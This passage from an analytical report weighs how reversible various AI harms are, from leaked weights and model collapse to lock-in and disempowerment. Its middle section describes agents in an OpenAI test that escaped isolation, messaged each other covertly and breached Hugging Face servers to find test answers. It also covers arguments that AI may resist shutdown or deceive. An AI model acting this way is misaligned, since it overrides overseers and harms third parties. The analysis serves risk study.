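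A model's lack of knowledge is also a limited protection when a user can supply what is missing. O'Brien's team found that a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a suitable textbook or paper.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible under any plausible limits, but it doesn't necessarily cause irreversible harm, and most downloaded models do no serious damage. The largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which Tse and colleagues argue concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. That protection weakens as hardware gets cheaper. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Their developers can't withdraw these models, and the damage to the people depicted may last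 for life.

### What open release gives defenders

Permanence also has advantages. No company or government can switch off a downloaded model, so a hospital that runs one can't lose it overnight as Fable's customers did. Security teams can adapt an open model and run it on their own computers without sending sensitive code to anyone. Some safety research, including work on how models represent information internally, requires access to the weights. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in 2025, outside researchers could study a nearly state-of-the-art system without its developer's permission.

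Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. After OpenAI's models broke into the company's systems in July 2026, he argued for openness, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). His business depends on open models, but the argument has independent support. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

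The argument that open models help defenders is stronger in some fields than in others. A defender can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it, and the same model can help with both steps. Defending against a new pathogen may take a vaccine, factories and months of work, and an open model speeds up only part of that. Even in software, owners leave many known flaws unfixed for years. The balance between defenders and attackers therefore depends on who can act first on what they learn from the model.

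Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes both banning open models and exempting them from duties to reduce risk. If a release cannot be reversed, any review has to happen before it.

### Stolen weights and distillation

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same thing as someone who downloads an open model. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating. LLaMA was far weaker than the frontier models of 2026, but the leak shows how hard it is to recall weights once they are public.

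Stolen model weights can be easier to contain than published ones if only one group has them, but the developer can never be sure that's the case. Even if police seize the thief's computer, they can't tell whether the weights were copied elsewhere. The developer's best chance is to detect the theft while the weights are still being transferred. After that, changing passwords prevents further thefts but doesn't recover the weights already taken.

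Distillation copies what a model can do without copying the model itself. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker one on the answers. The result approximates the stronger model but may lack its safeguards. In March 2023, Stanford researchers built a chatbot called Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They soon took their public demonstration offline, partly because it made things up, but the data and code were already public.

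The owner of a hosted model can close suspicious accounts or limit how many questions each customer asks, but neither step affects answers that a rival has already saved or a model already trained on them. American officials allege that Chinese companies have distilled proprietary US models, and some have suggested restricting Chinese open models in response. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. Sanctions could make distillation more expensive, but they couldn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

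The amount of harm distillation does is less clear than its permanence. A rival's model improves through both distillation and the rival's own research, and outsiders can seldom tell how much each contributed. The original developer's loss is mostly commercial, but the public is at risk if distillation spreads a dangerous ability before defenders are ready.

### Agents that act outside their task

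An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or visiting websites, as well as producing text. A developer can lose track of what an agent is doing even while the agent's model stays on the developer's own computers.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models in what it believed was an isolated environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages, reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems to look for answers to their test. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some agents declined to take part. Many of the tasks may have been unsolvable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with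 one another.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained internal passwords and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) reported about 17,600 recovered agent actions over five days. He wrote that the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently related to test material, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to software it had shipped. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or services.

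Hugging Face had caught and contained the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. It began stopping the tests, quarantined the research model's weights and paused some training. Most of the damage was the kind engineers can repair in days or weeks by replacing passwords and rebuilding servers. The exposure of private data can't be reversed, because people who have read the data can't be made to forget it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the OpenAI models involved, had copied some private test data into a public dataset.

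Detection took much longer than repair. The first unauthorised message between agents dates from 12 May, 68 days before the alarm. An OpenAI team noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how extensive it was. They rebuilt the affected system, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

OpenAI used a powerful model in these internal tests without the safeguards it already applied for customers, which closely matches the critics' complaint. The company later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

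OpenAI could end the incident because it was running the model. If the model's weights had been openly released, no single company could have stopped every copy. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable capabilities soon. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The OpenAI incident involved a closed model, so it doesn't refute them, but it does show the value of being able to shut a model down centrally.

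In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries about a group of agents that is just as misaligned (as ready to pursue goals its developers didn't intend) but more capable. He wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

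This is a forecast, and Amodei doesn't derive it from a model or give it a probability. It also depends on safeguards failing to improve. Ordinary botnets offer some evidence of how hard recovery might be. Police in several countries took down Emotet, a large criminal botnet, in January 2021, and its operators were rebuilding it by that November. An AI botnet might adapt faster than one run by people, but unlike ordinary botnets it would need access to large data centres, because most home computers can't run a frontier model. Governments and companies can find those data centres and shut them down.

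### Model collapse and the original data

Model collapse is a decline in quality that can occur when developers train AI models on the output of earlier models. It became one of the best-known claims of irreversible AI harm after Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* in *Nature* in 2024. They found that training indiscriminately on this output causes "irreversible defects" because rare features of the original data disappear.

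This happens partly by chance. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains an unusual dialect word, and a model learns that frequency perfectly. If it generates 1,000 new sentences, the probability that none contains the word is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the word is missing and the next model trains only on those sentences, the word will be absent from its training data and from that of any model trained on its output. Shumailov and colleagues saw a related decline when they repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text from the previous version. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was minor.

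In Shumailov's main experiments, new data replaced the old in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues added the new data to the old instead, and model collapse did not occur in their tests with language models, image models and models of molecular structure.

They also proved the result for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line or plane to data. Let E be the first model's test error. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n × E. If each generation adds the same amount of new data to what is already there, the error is

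E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64 × E. After 100 generations, replacing the data multiplies the error by 100, while keeping it multiplies the error by about 1.63.

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is different from losing what it has already learned. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in the research. They argued that several of the most alarming predictions assume developers throw away their real data, which developers don't usually do.

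Any developer that has kept the original data can therefore reverse a model's collapse by training a replacement, probably within months and at a cost well within a rich country's budget. Repairing the public record is harder. AI-written text has mixed with human writing on the web since late 2022, and no tool reliably separates them. Older archives survive, but they can't show how people write now.

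### Loss of human control

In each case so far, someone could still respond, even if they couldn't repair everything. Loss of control is the extreme case because it could take that ability away. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". If it is impossible, the harm is irreversible by definition; otherwise, reversing it depends on what people can give up. They might have to shut down networks or power grids that people need to survive. Gruetzemacher also warns that a system might leave dormant copies behind, so that control is lost again when the shutdown ends.

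The usual argument that people could permanently lose control of AI begins with a system that pursues a goal nobody intended. Correcting the system or shutting it down would prevent it from reaching that goal, so for almost any goal, it helps the system to gain resources, preserve itself and resist interference. If the system is capable enough to succeed, people can no longer correct it. People could also lose control in other ways, such as by gradually coming to depend on AI, but the argument that the loss would be permanent is strongest for this one.

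Researchers have observed only some of these steps. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control. They rated the evidence for it as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. Only two studies examined autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself and keeps running without human help, and they had conflicting results. None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

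The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the OpenAI incident. In that incident, agents got around real controls and attacked real companies, which supplies some of the missing evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". It was arguably a loss of control as Uuk and colleagues define the term, which is that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. It wasn't one under the definition Gruetzemacher uses, because OpenAI regained control at a cost it could bear. OpenAI's account doesn't show the model surviving on its own after the company cut it off.

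The remaining steps are inferences, since nobody has observed an AI system that people tried seriously to stop and couldn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that there was still too little evidence to tell reliably whether today's capabilities would scale up to loss of control. More testing may not settle the question, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape permanently would risk letting it escape. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small, and the theoretical argument can't show how large it is.

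The verdicts under the 30-year limit are as follows.

| Harm | Who could reverse it | Time needed | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to a dangerous hosted model | The developer, or a government with legal authority | Hours | Observed in June 2026 | Reversible |
| Misuse before a hosted model's withdrawal | Depends on the damage | Days to never | Depends on the case | No general verdict |
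| Publication of dangerous open weights | Nobody | Never | Release and some misuse observed | Release irreversible; harm depends on use |
| Theft of weights | Nobody, once the copy is out | Never | Observed with a weaker model in 2023 | Irreversible in practice |
| Distillation of a dangerous ability | Nobody, once the trained model has spread | Never | Method observed; scale of harm disputed | Spread irreversible; harm uncertain |
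| The Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Days to weeks | Observed in July 2026 | Mostly reversible, except for copied data |
| A persistent AI botnet | Governments, network operators and data centres together | Unknown | Forecast | Undetermined |
| Model collapse | Any developer with the original data | Probably months | Experiments and proofs | Reversible |
| Loss of human control | Possibly nobody | Possibly never | Early steps observed; permanence inferred | Irreversible if regaining control is impossible; otherwise depends on cost |

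## Dependence on AI that becomes hard to undo

A hospital that buys an AI system to read scans can cancel the contract a year later. By then, it may have hired fewer radiologists, scheduled appointments around the system's speed and let its staff get out of practice. After ten years, cancelling would be much harder, even though each decision could have been reversed when it was made. Lock-in often develops this way, and undoing it would require people to change their habits, jobs and institutions.

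### How a small lead becomes lock-in

The best-known model of the process comes from economics. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. People choose in turn, and each keeps whichever technology is worth more to them when they choose.

Suppose half of the people value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. People from the two groups choose in random order, and each person who adopts a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone who chooses later.

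At first, everyone picks their favourite. Say the first five people are an A-lover, a B-lover and three more A-lovers, so A has four adopters and B has one. The sixth person, a B-lover, would get 8 + 4 = 12 from A and only 10 + 1 = 11 from B, so they choose A, as does everyone after them. In general, a B-lover prefers A when 8 + *a* > 10 + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B; that is, when A leads by more than 2.

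Until one technology gets that far ahead, the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. The gambler's ruin formula gives the chances below, assuming that a B-lover who finds the two technologies equally attractive stays with B.

| A's lead | What a B-lover gains by choosing A over B | Chance that A takes the rest of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 50% |
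| 1 | −1 | 67% |
| 2 | 0 | 83% |
| 3 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 98 | 100% |

If the first two people happen to prefer A, its chance of winning the market rises from 50% to 83%. The market locks in after nine adoptions on average, and the chance that it is still open after 40 is only 0.4%.

The middle column also shows what it would cost to reverse the outcome. A subsidy of just over 1 would persuade the next B-lover to choose B when A leads by 3, but the subsidy has to exceed 98 when A leads by 100. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) used an earlier version of the model to conclude that small taxes and subsidies can't shift a market once it has locked in. He also described markets that don't lock in. Two technologies can survive side by side if the benefits of wider use level off, and the market tends to divide between competitors if wider use makes a technology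 more expensive, as when hydroelectric power runs out of good dam sites.

The spread of AI probably encourages further adoption in some ways and discourages it in others. Each office that adopts an AI tool gives other software companies a reason to connect to it and adds to the number of workers who know how to use it. But heavy demand can push up the price of computing power.

### Why harmful lock-in may be rare

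Lock-in isn't clearly harmful in this example, since half of the people would be disappointed whichever technology won. In a second example from Arthur's article, the outcome is plainly worse. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and becomes the better technology once enough people use it. Each person considers only the current payoff, so everyone chooses A, and B never gets enough users to overtake it.

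In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that this outcome depends on what people know and who owns the technologies. If everyone can see the payoffs and expects many adopters, they can all choose B from the beginning. If only the owner of B understands its potential, the owner can pay early adopters to take it and recover the money from later ones. On one reading of Arthur's figures, with 100 eventual adopters, the owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these payments and the owner of A only 1,450.

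Liebowitz and Margolis also object to treating every lasting effect of history as the same. Someone who parts their hair on the left for life because they once happened to has lost nothing. A buyer who commits to a machine that later proves inferior may regret it, but made no mistake if nobody could have known. A market has failed only if a better choice was both known and feasible, which they argue requires quite restrictive assumptions.

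Their main example is home video. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Betamax tapes at first held only an hour of recording. In 1977 RCA launched a machine in the rival VHS format that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. In Arthur's simple model, Betamax's lead should have been decisive. Buyers abandoned Betamax because VHS offered longer recording time, which they cared about and could easily compare.

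This argument is weaker when the buyer doesn't bear the harm. A hospital administrator can compare the price and accuracy of two AI systems, but neither supplier earns much by preserving the skills of doctors who might have to work without AI. Many of the institutions that critics worry about, such as courts, schools and armies, don't choose their methods in a market. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their claim to private markets and acknowledged that less was known about other settings. Their reply also doesn't solve the problem of people who choose sensibly, learn too late that they chose badly, and then have to pay a lot to leave.

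### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote about that problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the example of the A-lovers and B-lovers, if A had a harmful side effect that nobody could detect until 40 people had adopted one technology or the other, the market would almost certainly have locked in before anyone knew.

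Collingridge recommended choosing decisions that are easy to correct, and then actively looking for signs of error. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. He favoured options that leave others open, systems that people can keep under control, and arrangements in which a mistake does little damage. A ministry following his advice might prefer several small, short-term AI contracts to one large system for the whole civil service, even if the large system were cheaper per user.

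Keeping arrangements flexible often means giving up economies of scale. It also helps only if someone notices the error, and a harm that builds up over 20 years could go unnoticed in every annual review.

However, entrenchment need not be permanent. Arthur's 1983 paper uses the side of the road people drive on as an example of lock-in. Once almost everyone keeps to the left, no ordinary reward would persuade an individual driver to keep to the right. Yet after years of preparation, Sweden switched from left to right on a single morning in September 1967. The switch was possible because the government could make all drivers change sides together.

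A situation can last for decades simply because nobody with enough authority and money tries to change it. To count as irreversible under the 30-year limit used for the harms of AI models, it would have to persist despite a serious attempt to change it.

### Lost skills

Doctors use colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, to find growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

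In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced such a system with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, but their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of about 60 patients in every 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

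*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. It also notes that Budzyń's team did not assign examinations at random. The patients examined without AI may have differed before and after AI was introduced, and detection rates may have been changing for seasonal or other reasons. Three months is also too short to tell whether the doctors would have got worse, levelled off or adapted.

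A Norwegian trial came closer to testing whether any loss of skill lasts. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, each working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which they could record without waiting for laboratory results.

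| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. However, the estimate for experienced doctors does not rule out a modest decline, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase. Individually, six doctors did worse, five did better and two did about the same.

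Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may be a temporary effect that fades after doctors stop using AI. Budzyń's team measured the unaided work of doctors who were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't confirm it. Nobody measured how the Norwegian doctors performed unaided during the AI phase, so they may have lost a skill and regained it, or never lost it.

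Other research also makes a general decline look less certain. Okumura and colleagues, whose work Pedersen's team summarises, found that unaided detection rates did not fall over the three years after AI was introduced, although doctors may have been improving with experience anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study covered only six doctors.

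If a hospital found that its doctors had lost the skill, it could probably retrain them. Pedersen's team cites research suggesting that trainees reach an adequate detection rate after about 325 examinations of men and 539 of women. At ten examinations a week, a trainee could complete both in under two years. A determined effort at retraining would fail only if there were too few skilled teachers, willing patients or chances to practice without AI. That could happen if a country trained every new doctor with AI until the last doctors with unaided experience had retired. Even then, doctors could presumably relearn the skill without experienced colleagues, since the first doctors to perform colonoscopies had none.

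The profession's loss of skill looks reversible, but an early drop in performance still matters because a patient whose cancer goes undetected in the meantime may not survive.

### Narrowing of ideas

A hospital can check its detection rate, but a society has much more trouble noticing that its beliefs have become too uniform, or that most people are wrong in the same way.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots could cause both. Developers train language models on what people write and on which answers they like. People then consult the models and absorb some of their opinions, which end up in the next round of training data. A user who hears her own view from a chatbot may take it as independent confirmation, even though the model learned that view partly from users like her.

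The paper puts this into a mathematical model. One AI system and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown number, and the users keep taking imperfect measurements of it. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's opinion and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means as much trust as in one's own opinion. The group becomes ever more confident in a false answer if

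(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, both weights only need to be slightly above 0.1. The left side of the formula is the factor by which an old opinion's weight grows or shrinks on each round trip from the users to the AI and back. If the factor is 1.1, an opinion has about 117 times its original weight after 50 round trips, and early errors outweigh new evidence. If the factor is 0.9, the opinion has about 0.5% of its original weight after the same number of trips.

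The paper treats the resulting state as irreversible, but in these equations it lasts only while trust stays high. With 100 users, λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.11, the factor is 1.1. If the users halve their trust in the AI, the factor drops to 0.55. Old opinions then lose almost half their weight in each round trip, while fresh measurements keep moving the estimate towards the truth.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played people with opinions on a contested question, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported them back. On all four questions tested, initially varied opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. But the simulated people received only the authority's summary and no new evidence about the question, and they had instructions about how much to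 trust the authority. Unlike real people, they also shared the habits of a single model.

For evidence about real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, focusing on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. If the feedback loop exists, diversity should begin to fall, or fall faster, when a new version trained on more recent human data replaces an old one. They found this pattern at all three version changes for which they had data.

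The other results are less consistent. Over the whole period, the diversity of these value-related concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six calculations pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers don't know what caused the drops, and they call the evidence preliminary. An update might have changed what people used the chatbot for without changing what they believed. What people type into a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to their opinions.

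The study gives some reason to look for a feedback loop, but very little reason to think that people couldn't escape one. A false belief could survive a determined attempt to correct it only if people kept trusting AI systems that all favoured it and ignored books, experiments and one another. A developer could retrain a model on older or more varied sources within months. The greater difficulty is that people who share a false belief don't see anything to correct. The belief that the sun goes round the earth, one of the paper's examples of a shared error, dominated European astronomy for well over a thousand years. Astronomers eventually overturned it, but for most of that time nobody could have done so within 30 years.

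### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they depended on people. Companies needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that left its members unable to work or survive would eventually die out. AI could end that dependence. Unlike the argument about sudden loss of control, this one does not require any AI system to rebel.

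Dependence begins in the economy, where companies use AI to replace employees, and later the managers who make decisions, as it becomes cheaper and better than people at more kinds of work. A company that refuses loses business to one that doesn't. Wages shrink as a share of income, and people have less influence as workers and customers.

A government that can collect most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens and has less reason to care what ordinary taxpayers want. States funded mainly by oil are a partial precedent. Officials may also rely on AI to draft, apply and interpret laws, until few people understand the legal system well enough to challenge it.

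AI is producing more of what people read, watch and discuss. Ideas that are bad for people can spread more easily when culture no longer depends on human work. Governments and companies also gain new ways to influence opinion, which makes it harder for citizens to organise.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. People without wages have less money to spend on politics, and a government that doesn't need them has less reason to protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could be global and permanent, and could even end in extinction, because people need substantial resources to live well. They argue that this could happen even if each AI system did what its developer intended, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

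*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, disputes the economic step in the argument that people will gradually lose power to AI. It argues that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own the companies, land and computers, so they will receive the income, and governments can tax it. Most people might lose power, but a small group of owners and officials would keep it. The author finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies could also lose control if they had truthful AI advisers, and guesses that a scenario in which every human loses power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned systems.

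Defenders of the original argument answer that even presidents and chief executives largely do what their institutions require. An AI adviser might correctly tell a president that only a complete reform of government would help, but the president might be unable to carry it out. It's also unclear how much the objection should reassure everyone else. If a small elite held all the power and no longer needed the public's labour, the majority might find that just as hard to reverse.

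The same essay argues that a gradual process leaves time to respond, and that people would see the problem growing and could use AI to help solve it. This is a good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable, but it assumes that people will remain able to respond throughout the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect that ability to decline as the process continues.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Petr Jedlička, 2026) instead criticises the scenario for leaving out conflict. The scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, as if people would watch their own decline without resisting. Jedlička points to the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. People may also resist early, because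 they react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has already done. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could each cause AI to follow a different path from the American one.

These examples suggest that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters who won limits on how studios could use AI had bargaining power because the studios still needed them. If AI could write the scripts, a strike would cost the studios little. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed while employers and governments still depend on human work.

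A commenter on the online version of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and firmer evidence, which is fair. Each step the paper describes is plausible, and some have historical parallels, but it doesn't document a society that has gone through the whole sequence.

Disempowerment could survive a determined attempt to reverse it only if the people it harmed lacked the votes, money, labour and force to compel a change. Anyone who still had such power would have to be unwilling to use it, or unable to agree with others on how. Both conditions would have to hold in every country strong enough to influence the rest. A country that kept people in charge could show others an alternative and help them adopt it, but only if it could withstand economic and military competition from countries that had handed more decisions to AI.

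## Why keeping options open has value

Collingridge advised governments to choose decisions that are easy to correct, even at some extra cost. Two economics papers help work out how much extra cost is reasonable. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) concluded that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can reduce the project's net benefits, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the project. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that a planner who replaces every unknown quantity with its average will choose irreversible projects too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

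Their result applies when nobody can undo a choice, its consequences are uncertain, and information about them will arrive later. In that situation, a positive expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is not enough to justify making the choice now. A planner who waits to cut down the forest can still decide to keep it if the new information favors that.

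### A worked example

Suppose a government is deciding whether to deploy an AI system over two periods of equal length. There is an 85% chance that the system is safe and yields a benefit of 10 in each period, and a 15% chance that it is harmful and causes a loss of 40 in each period. The units could be billions of dollars.

| Choice | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
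| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if safe | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Deploy now, withdraw after one period if harmful | 2.5 | 8.5 | 11 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A period of deployment without knowing whether the system is harmful is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5 on average. If the government already knows, the average rises to 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, because the government doesn't use a harmful system.

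Waiting is worth 3.5 more than irreversible deployment, because the government gives up 2.5 in the first period but avoids an average loss of 6 in the second. Irreversible deployment would still pass a simple cost-benefit test, because its expected value is positive.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the value of the information as

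E[max(deploy, don't deploy)] − max(E[deploy], E[don't deploy]),

where E means the expected value and the payoffs are those of the second period. Here that is 8.5 − 2.5 = 6. The result can never be negative, because a government that receives useless information can simply ignore it.

The information is worth 6 to a government that has already decided to wait. The option to wait is worth only 3.5, because waiting means giving up 2.5. Fisher argued that these two quantities, the first from environmental economics and the second from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on business investment, are formally equivalent. But his proof cancels terms that are equal only if the government would have waited even without new information. Here it would not have, so the two values differ. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) treats them as two concepts.

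Irreversible deployment has a positive expected value whenever the chance of harm is below 20%, but it beats waiting only if that chance is below about 11%. Between those figures, a government that ignores the information it will receive later would deploy when it should wait. Below 11%, the government should deploy immediately, even though it can never reverse the decision. Impatience could also change the result, but only if the government valued second-period payoffs at less than 42% of first-period payoffs.

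Li argues that AI systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early because they treat a decision as a single calculation. That criticism applies to calculations that leave out the later choice. A calculation that includes the later choice still maximises expected value, and it favours waiting.

Deployment that the government can withdraw is the best choice, worth 11, but withdrawing it doesn't undo a loss of 40 in the first period. It also depends on someone noticing the harm in time. If the probability of noticing a harmful system during the first period is *s*, this choice is worth 5 + 6*s*, which is better than waiting and learning the truth only if *s* is above 58%. OpenAI's agents exchanged unauthorised messages for 68 days before the company's alarm went off. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them, so its choice is worth 5.

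### Where the information comes from

If the government learns nothing by waiting, immediate deployment is better, at 5 compared with 2.5, because delay only loses a period of benefits. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis likewise states that uncertainty and irreversibility change the decision rule only if there is also a chance to learn more.

Anyone who proposes a delay therefore needs to explain what people will learn during it, and how. Suppose research during the first period has a probability *r* of exposing a harmful system. Waiting is then worth 2.5 + 6*r*, which beats irreversible deployment only if *r* is above 42%. A serious testing programme might push *r* above 42%, but a pause in which everybody stops work probably wouldn't.

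Delay can also be worthwhile if it makes the technology safer. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* includes this possibility alongside that of gaining better information. If engineers used the delay to build safeguards that cut the loss from 40 to below about 23, waiting would be better than irreversible deployment even if nobody learned whether the system was harmful.

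*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), which proposes a cap on how fast a technology can scale up, distinguishes two ways of learning about a technology's risks. Learning by waiting happens as time passes, without using the technology more, while learning by doing comes from using it or scaling it up.

A country that waits for evidence about a new technology can depend on other countries to use it first. The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration withheld approval from 1960 because she found the safety data inadequate. By late 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected around 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey's decision largely spared American families, but much of the evidence that justified the delay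 came from harm to children elsewhere. If every country had waited, regulators would have needed better tests to discover the danger. Similarly, a country that delays AI on its own may learn from other countries' mistakes, but a worldwide pause would remove that source of information.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing one such as AI. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and if it does, some sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will happen, so more sectors can safely adopt the technology.

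Let O be a sector's yearly output with the old technology and N its output with AI, growing at rates g_O and g_N. After a disaster, AI causes damage of δ × N a year. In the version used for their example, a sector should adopt AI when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

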